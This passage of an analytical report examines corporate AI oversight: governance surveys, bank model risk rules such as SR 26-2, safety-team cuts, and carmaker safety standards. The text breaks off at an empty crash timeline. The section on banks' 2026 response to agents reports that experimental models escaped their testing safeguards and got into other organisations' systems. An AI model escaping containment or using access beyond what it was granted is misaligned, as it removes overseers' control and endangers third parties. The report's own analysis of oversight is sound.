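The study would count a bank that shows its model inventory only to its regulator as having no register. Few investors or customers ask to see a register, while annual reports are partly meant to describe the board's work, so some of the drop from 40% to 2.7% must reflect what companies choose to publish. Lawyers may also prefer that companies not make public promises about human oversight, since claimants could quote them against the company.

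The study could just as easily overstate a company's oversight. The researchers did not check whether a committee had met or a policy had changed anything, and they could hardly have done so for nearly 3,000 companies. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, would have scored well. Independent checks of companies' claims are also very rare. In this study, the world's largest on the subject, about 9% of companies say they have controls against bias, and 2% of those, or roughly five companies, mention a third-party audit.

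The figures are therefore best read as showing what outsiders can find out. They are more informative when sectors under similar pressure to disclose differ sharply, as with registers, and least informative as estimates of how many companies follow a practice at all. People who oversee AI for a living can better describe what happens inside companies, although they have their own interests.

### Oversight as an extra duty

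In the spring of 2024, the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, surveyed more than 670 privacy professionals and their colleagues in 45 countries. Sentinella and colleagues analysed the answers for the IAPP and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They found that 77% of the respondents' organisations were working on AI governance, but very few had a separate department for it. Privacy teams had the main responsibility in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance teams in 22%, IT in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%.

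A privacy association hears from many privacy specialists, so the first of those figures may be too high. But the UNESCO study, which used public documents, found a similar pattern. The resource that companies named most often for governing AI was the data protection officer, who monitors how a company handles personal information. The study puts this at 11%, though it is unclear whether that means 11% of all companies or of those with such a resource. Either way, the officer appears to be about three times as common as an AI ethics committee. Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024), in *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, found that over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on responsibilities beyond their existing jobs.

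Companies have sensible reasons to give AI oversight to privacy staff. Under European data protection law, these staff already assessed risky uses of personal data before those uses began, and they had forms, contacts in each department and some practice in giving colleagues unwelcome news. Adding questions about AI to an existing form is quick. IBM did something similar when it extended its system for tracking privacy assessments, and it later renamed its Chief Privacy Office the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The legal and data protection department at the recruitment company Randstad noticed the legal implications of AI in 2018, brought in the IT department, and still runs AI governance. Mastercard's privacy and data strategy teams worked together for almost five years before the company combined them in 2022 into a central AI governance programme, with lawyers, compliance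 officers and data scientists.

These examples are flattering, since the companies supplied them. They also show the limits of using privacy procedures to oversee AI. A privacy assessment checks whether a company may use someone's data and whether it keeps the data safe. A lending model can pass both checks and still refuse people who would have repaid. A model that predicts when a machine will break down may use no personal data at all, so the privacy team might never review it, even though a wrong prediction could injure someone. Mastercard seems to have understood this, since it brings in other experts depending on the risk, such as an intellectual property lawyer or a security specialist. A company that simply adds "AI" to its data protection officer's job title has a procedure but lacks the knowledge needed to apply it to AI.

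The privacy teams that are given AI oversight seem to be shrinking. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Some 43% called their budget underfunded, and half expected it to fall within a year. More reported a shortage of technical staff (47%) than of legal and compliance staff (37%), and technical staff are the ones who might recognise a fault in a model.

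The median could have fallen from eight to five because more small companies answered the second survey, as ISACA doesn't appear to have followed the same teams from one year to the next. ISACA and the IAPP also sell training and certificates, so both gain when employers believe they are short of qualified people. But the drop is large, and it is consistent with respondents' pessimism about their budgets.

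The IAPP also found that 64% of respondents thought their AI governance budget was too small for their organisation's obligations and aims, while 18% thought it was enough. About two-thirds of the programmes led by privacy or legal teams had less than $100,000, which in many cities would pay for one experienced specialist at most. Satisfaction was common only with budgets above $5 million, which 62% of respondents thought sufficient. Few managers say they have too much money, so the difference in satisfaction between small and large budgets is more persuasive than the overall level of complaint.

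Only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no more people for AI governance in the next year, and the average organisation expected to need about ten. Yet only 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional. The report refers sometimes to hiring people and sometimes to "tasking" them, so the likeliest explanation is that most organisations meant to give the work to people they already employed. These answers date from 2024, and the EU's rules and the spread of AI agents may have increased some budgets since then.

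The neglect hypothesis predicts that companies will add AI to people's existing jobs. Inheritance also involves this, because an existing office can't take on AI without giving somebody more work. The difference is whether the company enlarges the office as its work grows. According to ISACA's figures, the typical company has recently shrunk the office instead.

### Counting AI staff at banks

Large banks have many people working on AI. The research firm Evident, which ranks banks by AI adoption, covered 50 of them in its 2025 index. It tracked nearly 90,000 employees in AI jobs, 24.8% more than a year earlier, while the banks' total headcount grew by 5.3%, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Nearly half of those employees worked at ten banks, the trade publication Banking Dive reported. That is an average of about 4,500 at each of the ten and about 1,100 at each of the other forty.

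Evident (2025) estimated that about one in fifteen employees at the US bank Capital One worked on AI, compared with roughly one in forty at JPMorgan Chase, which has more AI staff in total. Capital One added over 2,200 AI staff, mostly by buying the card company Discover. This was about an eighth of the increase across all 50 banks covered.

The total is a poor measure of oversight, because it combines people who build AI with people who check it. It covers AI development, data engineering, software implementation, product management and model risk. Only model risk is mainly about catching errors, and the published summaries of the index don't give the number of staff who do it. Private Banker International has a partial breakdown from a talent report that Evident issued earlier in 2025. In six months, staff numbers rose by 6% in AI development, 14% in data engineering and 42% in software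 implementation, though the last grew from a smaller base. All three groups build or install AI. The number of model-risk staff may have grown as quickly or hardly at all.

Evident also defines success in commercial terms. It claims in its talent report that more talent brings better outcomes, judging outcomes by the number and variety of AI uses that banks disclose and by their readiness to estimate the financial return. A bank with weak checks could do well on these measures, at least until something went wrong.

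In the newest edition of the ranking, published in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Capital One and Royal Bank of Canada took the first three places, on scores for talent, innovation, leadership and transparency, according to Crosman's *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens* (2026). Euronews' *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10 led by JPMorgan Chase* (2026) reports that HSBC dropped out of the top ten, leaving UBS as the only European bank there. Readers can't tell from such a ranking whether a bank slipped because it was slow or because it was careful.

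These numbers can't be combined into a meaningful ratio of AI builders to overseers. The average bank in Evident's 2025 index had about 1,800 AI staff, and the average organisation in the IAPP's survey wanted about ten people for AI governance. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 180 builders for every overseer, but the IAPP's respondents mostly work for much smaller organisations than these banks, the ten are staff they hoped to have in the coming year, and Evident's 1,800 already includes some overseers. Many ratios of safety staff to other staff circulate in debates about AI. Such a ratio is useful only if it is based on a count of the same organisation and defines who belongs on each side.

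### Safety teams at AI companies

Safety staff are hard to count even at AI companies, where safety is a recognised specialism. A researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its commercial value, and each company decides for itself whether to count that as safety work. Most public counts come from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work, and that about 16 remained. This is one person's estimate, and it leaves out other safety staff, such as those who deal with misuse by customers.

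OpenAI's reorganisations are better documented than its headcount. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 the company disbanded a team that advised on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, and in February 2026 it broke up its mission alignment team.

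Larger technology companies have also cut or split up teams that oversee AI. Microsoft reduced its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in a reorganisation, then laid off the remaining members in early 2023. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta split up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI products.

A company can close a safety team without reducing its safety work. Specialists who sit with product engineers may hear about problems earlier and find it easier to get them fixed. But they also report to a manager whose success depends on shipping the product, and no single person is left to speak for safety as a whole. Leike's complaint about computing power suggests that his team was weak before it was dissolved. Although it had well-known leaders and a public promise of resources, by his account it had trouble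 getting what it needed.

EU law gives companies that adopt AI an advantage in staffing oversight. It requires many companies that handle sensitive data on a large scale to have a data protection officer, and forbids them to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. A chief executive can quickly disband a superalignment team but can't abolish a post the law requires, although the officer's time and budget are much easier to cut.

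### The power to stop a launch

Reviewers prevent harm only if their findings change what the company does. The number of faulty systems stopped is the number detected multiplied by the share that managers act on, so when that share is low, hiring more reviewers prevents few additional launches. Suppose a company plans to launch 100 AI systems with serious faults. Its reviewers detect 60, and managers hold back a quarter of those, so 15 are stopped. If the company hires more reviewers and they detect 80, 20 are stopped. If it instead lets the existing reviewers block any system they find faulty, 60 are stopped.

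A powerful office also stops few faults if it has too few staff. If one person with a veto can examine only a tenth of the systems, that person can stop at most a tenth of the faults and will have to take the builders' word for the rest, as NASA's reviewers did before Challenger. Authority matters more than headcount once there are enough competent people to form an independent view. Some companies lack even that many, as Uber did when its self-driving arm had no dedicated safety manager.

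Reporting lines roughly indicate who has authority. In the IAPP's survey, the most senior person working on AI governance ultimately reported to the head of legal in 23% of organisations, to the chief executive in 17% and to the chief information officer in 14%. Only 4% reported to the chief risk officer, who usually runs the independent second line in the three lines of defence. Where the IT department led the work, 43% reported to the chief information officer. That officer is normally responsible for getting new systems running, so an overseer who wants to delay one has to ask the person in charge of delivering it.

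Sentinella and colleagues favour privacy teams or ethics and compliance teams to lead AI governance, and think IT and internal audit are poor candidates. They rely largely on how confident respondents were that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act. Confidence was 67% where privacy teams led, 74% where ethics and compliance teams did, and 36% where IT did, while 38% of respondents in audit were not confident at all. Confidence is an odd basis for choosing an overseer, because auditors' job is to question what colleagues tell them, and they may have known more about the gaps. A better reason to keep audit out of the lead is that auditors can't independently inspect a programme they run.

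Unclear mandates and a lack of senior representation seem to be bigger obstacles to AI oversight than unsupportive boards. Only 10% of the IAPP's respondents complained that their board did not support AI governance, while 35% said that the people doing the work had no representation at senior levels, and 44% named the lack of a clear mandate as an obstacle to reporting on AI governance. A board can therefore support oversight in general but leave its staff unsure whether they may refuse a particular system. Boards may also learn little from the reports they receive, since 61% of respondents said they lacked tangible measures to put in them.

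Some 39% of the organisations had a committee that dealt with AI, but the survey also counted committees that discuss AI among other topics, so a privacy committee that only briefly discusses AI would qualify. At Mastercard, a council of senior leaders reviews anything potentially high-risk and, together with the core team, advises departments on what to do. Its co-chairs are the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer, so one of the two presumably also wants AI to succeed commercially. Randstad's steering committee makes key decisions about the use of AI, and a separate advisory board considers the ethics. The telecommunications company TELUS lets any employee join a group that attacks new AI tools to find their weaknesses, and tells staff that it will not release a tool until testing has proven it safe. Of the three companies, TELUS comes closest to describing a condition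 that a launch has to meet, although it doesn't say who decides that a tool has passed.

The law protects data protection officers' independence and gives them access to top management, but they advise and monitor while the company makes the decisions. An officer can record an objection to an AI system, which may deter a cautious board because a regulator could read it later. The objection carries less weight when the fault has nothing to do with personal data.

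A power to stop launches can also have bad effects. Product teams may call a launch a pilot to avoid review, or tell the reviewers less. Delays can also do harm, for instance when customers lose money to fraud that a better detector could have caught. And reviewers with a veto may be afraid to use it, particularly if colleagues' bonuses depend on the launch. The formal power is therefore less informative than the record of its use: how many systems the reviewers delayed, how often senior managers overruled them, and whether those who objected kept their jobs. A company could keep this record in its AI register, beside the name of each system's owner.

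## How banks check models before and during use

Before generative AI, banks kept lists of their models as part of model risk management, a routine in which a bank tests a model before using it, limits what staff can do with it and monitors its performance. This is probably the best-developed control that any company adopting AI can inherit, but banks built it for models that produce numbers, such as credit scores.

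Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. US bank regulators define it more narrowly. Their current guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, uses the term to refer to "adverse financial consequences". Its examples are losses, errors in the accounts and poor business decisions, and do not include harm to applicants.

### One model's life at a large bank

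Suppose a large American bank that follows the practices in the guidance builds a model to score applications for personal loans. The model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank refuses anyone above 5%.

The bank adds the model to its inventory while developers are still working on it. The entry records the model's owner, its purpose and the data it uses. Having every model in one list also helps the bank look for shared weaknesses. If this model and the one that sets credit card limits use the same credit bureau's files, an error in those files would affect both.

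Next the bank rates the model's risk. The rating depends partly on the model itself, which is riskier if it is complex, needs many assumptions or learns from poor data. It also depends on the model's materiality, meaning how much business relies on its output and how important its purpose is. The bank uses this model to decide on about $400 million of new loans a year, so the model gets a high rating and a thorough review. For a model that forecasts queues at branches, the bank may do little more than list it and check occasionally that nobody has started using it for something more important.

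Materiality measures how important a model is to the bank. A model for small emergency loans might rate low because it handles little money, even though the applicants may have nowhere else to borrow.

Developers record their choices of data and method in enough detail for someone else to maintain the model. They test it first on borrowers left out of the training data, then on loans from a later period. The second test is usually harder because customers and the economy change.

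Next, people who did not build the model validate it. They start with its conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. A good validator would ask about the applicants the bank turned down. The training data cover only people who got a loan, so the developers don't know whether the others would have repaid, and the model may repeat the mistakes of the loan officers who refused them. Validators then compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did. They may also build a simpler model, such as a plain scorecard, as a benchmark. If it does nearly as well, the extra complexity is hard to justify.

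The bank can approve the model with limits. It might allow the model for loans of up to $25,000 to people with a salary, but not for the self-employed, because the training data contained too few of them. Even a sound model is dangerous when used for the wrong purpose. The guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. The bank should then warn the people who rely on the model and consider extra controls, such as tighter limits. Managers with a launch date to meet will often think their need is urgent, so it would be useful for an auditor to count how often the bank makes this exception.

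After launch, the bank monitors the model. If its performance declines, the bank can recalibrate it, rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to the model's output. Before the bank eventually withdraws the model, staff have to find every other system that uses its scores. They also need to keep its records in case a customer or an examiner asks about an old decision.

### When predictions drift

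Suppose the bank makes 10,000 of these loans each quarter. A year later it divides the share of borrowers who defaulted by the share the model predicted. Before launch, the bank decided that a ratio above 1.25 would force a review.

| Loans made in | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 1.03 |
| April to June 2024 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 1.10 |
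| July to September 2024 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 1.16 |
| October to December 2024 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 1.29 |

The first gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 loans and a true default rate of 3%, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 0.17 percentage points (the square root of 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 10,000). The last gap, 0.9 points, is about five times that. A recession could produce a gap this large by making many borrowers default together, but the model's predictions would still be too low, and the bank would need to know that.

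If a bank's model predicts 310 defaults among one quarter's loans and 400 borrowers default, the 90 extra defaults cost the bank $540,000 at $6,000 each. The delay in finding the error may cost more, because by the time the bank has a full year of results for those loans, it has made another 40,000 with the same model. Banks therefore also look for earlier signs, such as missed first payments or a change in who is applying.

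Reviewers might find that the bank began taking applicants from a price comparison website in 2024, and that these customers default more often than the model predicts. While the developers rebuild the model, the bank could apply an overlay that multiplies every predicted risk by 1.29. This would protect the bank quickly, but the bank would also reject some sound applicants. Someone who applied at a branch and whose risk was correctly predicted at 4.2% would now be scored at 5.4% and refused the loan.

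The ratio covers only people who got a loan. To learn about the others, the bank would have to lend to a few applicants it would normally reject, or buy data on how rejected applicants repaid other lenders.

A trigger also works only if people leave it in place. When the ratio reaches 1.29, a manager can argue that the economy is unusual and that 1.35 would be a more sensible limit. The argument may be right, but accepting a series of such arguments could produce the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described. The bank can record every exception and every change to a trigger, so that somebody can later see how far the limit has moved.

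### Three lines of defence and effective challenge

Banks divide this work into three lines of defence. The first is the lending managers and the developers, who take the risk and own the model. The second is an independent risk function, which includes the validators and sets the rules for the inventory, the ratings and the triggers. The third is internal audit. Auditors check that the validation was rigorous, usually without repeating it, and that staff follow the bank's policies. For example, they may confirm that the software stops loans above the approved limit.

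Three lines offer little protection if the second and third accept what the first tells them. The guidance therefore calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by people who can change the outcome. In its 2011 letter on model risk, the Federal Reserve said this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A validator needs competence to notice that a model was built on data from too few self-employed borrowers. Someone whose bonus depends on the volume of lending has an incentive not to mention the problem. And the head of lending can ignore a validator who has no influence, even if the criticism is sound.

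JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses of 2012 show that a model can pass review without much challenge. The bank's investment office adopted a new model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, and its reported risk fell by about half. The office went on to lose more than $6 billion. Osterrieder's teaching slides on model governance present the episode as traders modifying a model to reduce the risk they reported, but the bank's reviewers had approved the model, nine months after the Federal Reserve's letter. An internal inquiry later found that the reviewers had felt some pressure to hurry and had focused on the method and on test results that the investment office supplied. The model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look calmer than they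 were.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

That letter, SR 11-7, introduced guidance that the Federal Reserve wrote with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that badly underestimated how losses would pile up together.

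Although SR 11-7 was only guidance, banks spent heavily on regular validation, documentation and separate risk departments, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new texts. The comparison also reports complaints that examiners applied the guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that they need not validate their models every year.

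On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's introductory letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, as well as advances in modelling. The new text is shorter and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the main parts of validation but drops much of the detail on how to do it.

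SR 26-2 is not itself enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Under a footnote, the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely. The pressure may therefore come only after something has gone wrong, whereas validation is supposed to catch problems beforehand.

The most important change for safety culture concerns validators' independence. SR 11-7 dealt in detail with their reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". This is defensible, because a separate department that doesn't understand the model is not much use, and a smaller bank may have only two or three people who do. But outsiders can check a reporting line far more easily than they can judge rigour.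 Validators who report to the head of lending may also hesitate to challenge a model their boss wants.

Other changes have further reduced the pressure on banks. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August the two agencies told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. In October the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

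SR 26-2 still covers older kinds of AI, such as credit models that use machine learning. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says the agencies will "in the near future" issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

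In September, an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners, mainly on generative AI and agents. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, but it covers ordinary uses such as fraud detection and customer service. It sets no requirements for banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Many will probably do so anyway, since it shows them what an examiner may ask.

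### The British version

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority set out five principles for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (2023), which has been in force since May 2024. The principles apply to banks, building societies and some investment firms if they have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) |
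|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with assets of $1 billion or more | Banks with assets above $30 billion | Firms that use their own models to calculate capital |
| Validators' independence | Detailed expectations on reporting lines and pay | Enough independence to stay objective | Independent validation is one of the five principles |
| Responsibility | Detailed duties for the board and senior managers | Clear roles, which each bank assigns | A senior manager responsible for the whole framework |
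| Generative AI | Predates it | Excluded | Included where it informs business decisions |

The British principles, set out in the PRA's SS1/23, apply to any model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whether the bank built or bought it. They therefore cover generative models used this way. A bank has to assess its own compliance at least once a year, and a senior manager has to take responsibility for the whole framework. Since April 2026, under *LIAF01/26* (2026), the PRA has also expected these banks to assess the models they use for stress tests against the same principles.

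Rules that cover generative AI don't always explain how to check it. Financial Institutions News reports that UK regulators have written that they deliberately included factors relevant to AI in SS1/23 and intended to build on them in 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that SS1/23 predates the widespread use of generative AI and doesn't deal explicitly with all the risks of the technology. Britain's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has chosen to publish examples instead of new rules. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects good and poor practice from its supervision and from trials with firms.

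The PRA's approach seems safer because it makes somebody at each bank responsible for working out an answer. The American agencies can reply that a bad answer, applied rigidly, would waste validators' time and slow useful tools. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that definitive guidance may be impractical while the technology changes so fast, but argues that banks still have to face the risks.

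### Why generative AI strains the method

A bank can eventually check its credit model's predictions against which loans defaulted. If the bank uses generative AI to summarise customers' complaints, however, many different summaries could be acceptable, and the same complaint may produce a different one tomorrow. Validators have to decide which errors are serious, then read summaries to look for them.

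If reviewers read 500 summaries and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. This follows from the statistical "rule of three", which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.6%, a bank that produces 200,000 summaries a year would have 1,200 serious errors a year. The estimate also assumes that future complaints resemble those in the sample, which would stop being true if the bank began using the tool for, say, handwritten letters.

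A credit model also has a single purpose, while a general AI assistant can have many. Xiao (2026), in *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, describes banks racing to understand the risks of "multi-purpose bots". An employee might ask the same assistant to summarise a contract in the morning and draft a letter refusing a loan in the afternoon, so approving the assistant as a whole does little to show that either use is safe. Banks can instead assess each use separately, as the OCC's framework suggests. But new uses can appear faster than validators can review them, and if all the uses depend on one supplier's model, a single fault could affect them all.

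Generative models from outside suppliers are harder to check than a bank's own credit model, which stays the same until the bank changes it. A supplier may update its model while validators are still testing the previous version, and the bank may have no access to the code or training data. The bank's contract may entitle it to notice of changes, but staff still have to find out what each change did. They can run a fixed set of test questions after every update, though this reveals only changes that affect the answers to those questions.

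AI agents are even harder to check with this method because they act on their own output. A person can discard a bad summary, but a payment may be hard to recover once an agent has sent it. According to the American Banker article, SR 11-7 was written for individual models, each with an owner and a validator, while agents often work in chains in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose five agents handle a loan application in turn, and each does its part correctly 98% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chain handles only about 90% of applications correctly (0.98⁵), even though each agent could get an excellent result when validated separately.

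The OCC's framework usefully suggests rating a system more by what could happen if it fails and how much the bank allows it to do than by how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework is vaguer about validation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to systems that give varying answers or that suppliers continually update. More frequent checks make sense for such systems, but it is harder to see why the checkers should be less independent.

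### How banks responded to agents in 2026

Banks have had to deal with other people's agents as well as their own. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks trying to contain the risks from unvetted agents getting into customers' accounts.

In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were also restricting the agents they had built themselves. They did so after experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and got into the systems of other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Several banks set up teams to examine their own systems. They reduced what agents can reach and do, kept tests away from live systems, and planned how to keep operating if they had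 to shut an agent down. One source said that the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

Validation tries to establish whether a model is good enough to trust, while these access restrictions reduce the damage if it isn't. They therefore suit systems whose behaviour nobody can test thoroughly. The restrictions exist partly because banks brought the agents under existing programmes that control what people and systems can access. Banks also acted on a failure that had happened elsewhere, as a company with a good safety culture would.

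The timing reflects less well on the banks, since at least some were evidently running agents with wider access than they now think wise. Reuters relied on a few anonymous sources, who described what banks were doing but not how well it worked.

Supervisors asked banks more questions about AI over the same period. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that US examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. By October the questions were more specific, according to Reuters's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Three leading US regulators asked about banks' use of advanced models, including whether banks used Chinese technology, used agents in their cyber defence and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the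 European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months.

The questions that Anand and colleagues report are mostly about cyberattacks and financial stability, understandably, given the year's incidents. The answers wouldn't show whether a bank's assistant gives customers wrong advice about their mortgages. Examiners may well ask about that too, but a bank that doesn't expect the question will usually be less prepared for it.

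### A template for AI oversight, or paperwork

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. Harker used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, so he may be inclined to favour examiners, but the comparison with AI companies supports him. A bank has to accept its examiners, while outside review at Anthropic depends largely on the company's invitation. In a well-run bank, people who did not build the model also criticise it before launch and keep checking it afterwards.

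AI companies understand the newest models better than banks do, and they test for dangers that no bank validator would think of. A bank would struggle to judge whether a supplier's model had hidden aims. But most of what could go wrong at a bank is more ordinary, and a list of models, a named owner, written limits and a colleague with the authority to object would help with nearly all of it. These practices suit generative AI about as well as they suit credit scoring. However, the validation of credit models is effective largely because it compares predictions with outcomes, which is harder to do with generative AI.

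This makes the complaint about paperwork more serious for generative AI. The American Banker article argues that AI committees, policies and lists of approved tools can make a risk look handled when nobody has dealt with it. It points out that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal auditors. Meyer and Rowan expected formal rules and daily work to diverge where results are hard to judge. A validator who keeps passing bad credit models will eventually see borrowers default, but one who passes a bad chatbot may never see such clear evidence of the mistake. The article suggests testing whether a bank can name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

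Bankers who complained about SR 11-7 objected to validating unimportant models on a fixed schedule and documenting everything to the same standard. This wastes skilled people's time, and SR 26-2 sensibly links the effort to a model's importance. But in the same document, the agencies also relaxed their expectations about independence, which they didn't need to do to cut the paperwork.

Banks now have more freedom to decide how much of the old system to keep. Orrick suggests that they review policies built around fixed validation cycles and structural independence, and reconsider which tools still count as models. If large banks keep strong, separate validation teams when examiners no longer insist on them, that would be good evidence that independent checking has become the banks' own habit. If the teams shrink or move under the managers whose models they check, the practice depended largely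 on the supervisors.

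## Self-driving and driver assistance at carmakers and Uber

Carmakers, like banks, had people checking risky work long before they used AI. A bank can wait to see whether borrowers default, but a flaw in a car's brakes may kill someone the first time the driver needs them. Engineers therefore try to work out what could go wrong before a car goes on sale, and regulators can make the company fix defects afterwards. Carmakers have a lot of safety experience to pass on to their AI projects, provided those teams work closely enough with the rest of the company. But General Motors (GM) put its self-driving work in a largely independent subsidiary, and Uber had never built a car.

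### How carmakers control hazards

Safety work on a new car starts with hazard analysis. Engineers take one function, such as power steering, and list the ways it could misbehave in different driving situations. ISO 26262, an international standard from 2011, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Under it, engineers rate each hazard on three scales: how severe the injuries could be (up to 3), how often the car is in the relevant driving situation (up to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm (up to 3). Together, the ratings set a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can find the level quickly by adding the ratings: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality control.

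Suppose a fault could make the steering motor turn the wheel by itself at motorway speed. Someone could die (3), cars are often on motorways (4), and few drivers could correct the wheel in time (3), so level D applies. If nine in ten drivers could correct it, the last rating would drop to 2 and the level to C. That rating assumes there is a driver. Nobody in a robotaxi can correct a fault, and in a test car the rating depends on whether the person behind the wheel is watching.

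ISO 26262 requires companies to foster a safety culture. For level D systems, the assessors must be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority to release the product. This independent assessment is close to what banks call validation.

A car that relies on cameras and learned software can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. Low sun may blind a camera, or the car may encounter something its software never learned to recognise. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers these hazards, along with foreseeable misuse such as a driver who stops watching the road. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then use analysis and testing to find unknown hazards. The full standard appeared only in 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019.

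The evidence goes into a safety case, the kind of documented argument Google also requires before releasing a model. A safety case for automatic braking might contain the claim that the car will brake without cause less than once in so many million miles, and the tests that support this figure.

In the United States a carmaker certifies its own cars against federal standards, while European authorities approve each type of car before it goes on sale. American regulators rely more on recalls. A company that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and must repair the cars free of charge. If the defect is in software, the company may be able to repair it with a download.

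Carmakers sometimes mishandle defects in ordinary parts too. In 2014, GM recalled cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, about a decade after some of its engineers learned of the problem. GM's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths, and the company paid $900 million to settle a criminal case over hiding the defect. A subsidiary that inherited GM's habits would not necessarily have been safe.

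These controls may not reach a separate AI unit, for several reasons. ISO 26262 is voluntary in the US and applies to cars in series production, so a few dozen modified test cars fall outside it. The standard also suits parts that engineers can specify in advance, and they don't write a complete specification of a pedestrian for software that learns from examples. ISO published guidance on AI in road vehicles only in late 2024. The unit also usually hires from software and robotics companies, where people are used to releasing a product and fixing it later, and it faces pressure from its own investors and rivals.

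### Uber's crash in Tempe

Uber founded its self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015 and tested its software on modified Volvo XC90s. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was driving itself through Tempe at about 45 mph, the speed limit, when a 49-year-old woman walked across the road pushing a bicycle. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

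| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
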